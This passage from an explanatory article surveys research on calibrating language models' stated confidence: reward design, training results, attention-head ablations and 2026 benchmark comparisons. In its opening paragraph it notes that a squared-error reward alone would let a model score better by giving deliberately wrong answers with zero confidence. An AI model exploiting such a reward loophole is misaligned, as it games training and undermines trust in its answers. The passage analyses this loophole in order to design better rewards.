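When the stated confidence matches the probability p that the answer is right, the average reward is p², which increases with p. The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability, as Damani and colleagues prove.

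The reward for being right is essential. With the squared error alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, while an answer with an accurate confidence of 0.6 would earn −0.24 on average. Replacing the squared error with cross-entropy, which is also a proper scoring rule, fails even if the reward for being right is kept. The answer with 0.6 confidence would then earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, still less than the deliberately wrong answer.

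### What the new reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model couldn't always know the answer. They then measured its stated confidence on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
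|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Reward minus squared error | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

The pretrained model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models from the same series were well calibrated when measured by repeated sampling, so good calibration on one measure doesn't guarantee it on another.

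Training with the ordinary reward lowered the ECE on HotpotQA only because the model gave more right answers. The ECE after training was 37%, equal to the error rate, which means the model was almost always certain. On the other datasets, its accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose to 46%, again equal to the error rate.

The new reward nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. It worked less well on the other datasets, where the ECE was still high at 21%. A classifier trained to predict whether the answers were right did almost as well there, with an ECE of 24%, but it required a second model of the same size.

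Most of the gain came from the new reward, but part came from instructing the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. Adding this analysis to the model with the ordinary reward lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 37% to 34%. Leaving it out of the model with the new reward raised the ECE from 3% to 9%.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can estimate its chance of solving a problem before it starts, and the chance that its answer is right after it finishes. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that these two estimates need different training targets. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right five times. The target before reasoning is 5/8, or 0.625, for every attempt. The target after reasoning is 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

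They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a squared-error reward for each estimate. These are the ECEs of the confidence stated after the answer:

| Training | Maths | GPQA (science) | TriviaQA | SimpleQA (hard facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | 21.1% | 60.9% | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| One confidence, after the answer | 9.2% | 14.9% | 16.1% | 54.6% |
| Two confidences | 2.8% | 9.3% | 8.2% | 29.6% |
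| Two confidences, targets swapped | 2.4% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 52.9% |

The single-confidence method in the table uses the reward from Damani and colleagues. The best single-confidence method reached 5.9% on maths by mixing the two targets. Swapping the targets made no real difference on maths but raised the ECE on all three other datasets, so matching the target to the moment seems to matter most on unfamiliar questions.

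The advantage was smaller for a model with 30 billion parameters. Its ECE on maths was 2.2% with two confidences, compared with 2.7% and 2.9% for two single-confidence methods that were slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The maths figures may also be a little optimistic, because Finlay and colleagues chose the best saved version of each model using the same questions they used for the reported results. This doesn't affect the other three datasets.

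### Are particular attention heads responsible?

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find the heads responsible for confident errors. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the model's confidence was at least 0.5. For each group, they fitted a multiplier between 0 and 1 to each head's output to find which heads the answers depended on.

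They then switched off six to eight heads. Some of the candidate heads supported confident wrong answers, and others did nothing to support confident right ones. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this gave Llama-3.1-8B an ECE of 4.9%, compared with 5.7% with temperature scaling. The improvement was similarly small for two other models on that test, but larger on a set of medical questions, where Llama's ECE was 3.7% instead of 5.6%.

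The evidence that these heads cause overconfidence is weak. When Ren and colleagues switched off only the heads that supported confident errors, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four choices, and its ECE rose to 47%. Switching off randomly chosen heads did about the same damage. The targeted heads are evidently needed for other tasks too. All three models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024.

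### Measurements from 2026

Recent commercial models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning, while others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a given day. Five of the models had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 expected from guessing among four choices and stating 25% confidence.

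Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, had the worst score, 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The 0.002 difference is far too small to show that the models are better than people, especially with only one volunteer. The scores also reflect both refinement and calibration.

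*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) includes two models from mid-2026. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a stated confidence of at least 90% for all 123 of its answers to questions with clean evidence, with an average of 98.5%. Only 82.9% of those answers were right, so it made 21 errors when its stated confidence implied about 2.

Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated on the clean questions. Its 97 answers with at least 90% confidence had an average confidence of 94.5% and an accuracy of 94.8%. It was overconfident on the 20 answers with 80% to 89% confidence, of which only 13 were right. Across all its answers, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 2 points. When the evidence was buried, the gap grew to about 8 points, because accuracy fell from 89% to 81% while average confidence fell only from 92% to 88%. Shifted images affected older classifiers in a similar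 way.

Another measure is whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. The AA-Omniscience index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and doesn't penalize declining. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, the best models scored only slightly above 0. In a more recent version of the company's ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54.

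Claude Fable 5.1 has an index of 46 and answered 68% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 22% wrongly and declined about 10%. It therefore attempted about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. The index depends on knowledge as well as caution and doesn't use stated confidence, so the higher scores alone don't show that calibration has improved.

The largest errors come from a task with much less certain outcomes. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. It gave a probability for each and then attempted them all. After removing unsuitable problems, such as those already solved, Khaitan and colleagues had 87 left:

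| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solutions expected | Solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 22.1 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 11.8 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 12.3 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The stated probabilities implied that about 54 of the open conjectures would be solved, but only nine were. The expected calibration error was 51%, and stating 50% for every problem would have given a better Brier score.

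The list probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence because it contains only problems with high estimates. Selecting these favours problems whose chances the model overestimated, just as picking the best of 20 networks on validation data favours lucky ones. However, a mathematician who asked the model which problems to attempt would face the same bias.

The estimates were still useful for choosing between problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems where it had put its chance of success at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. The size of that advantage is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them based on related proofs.
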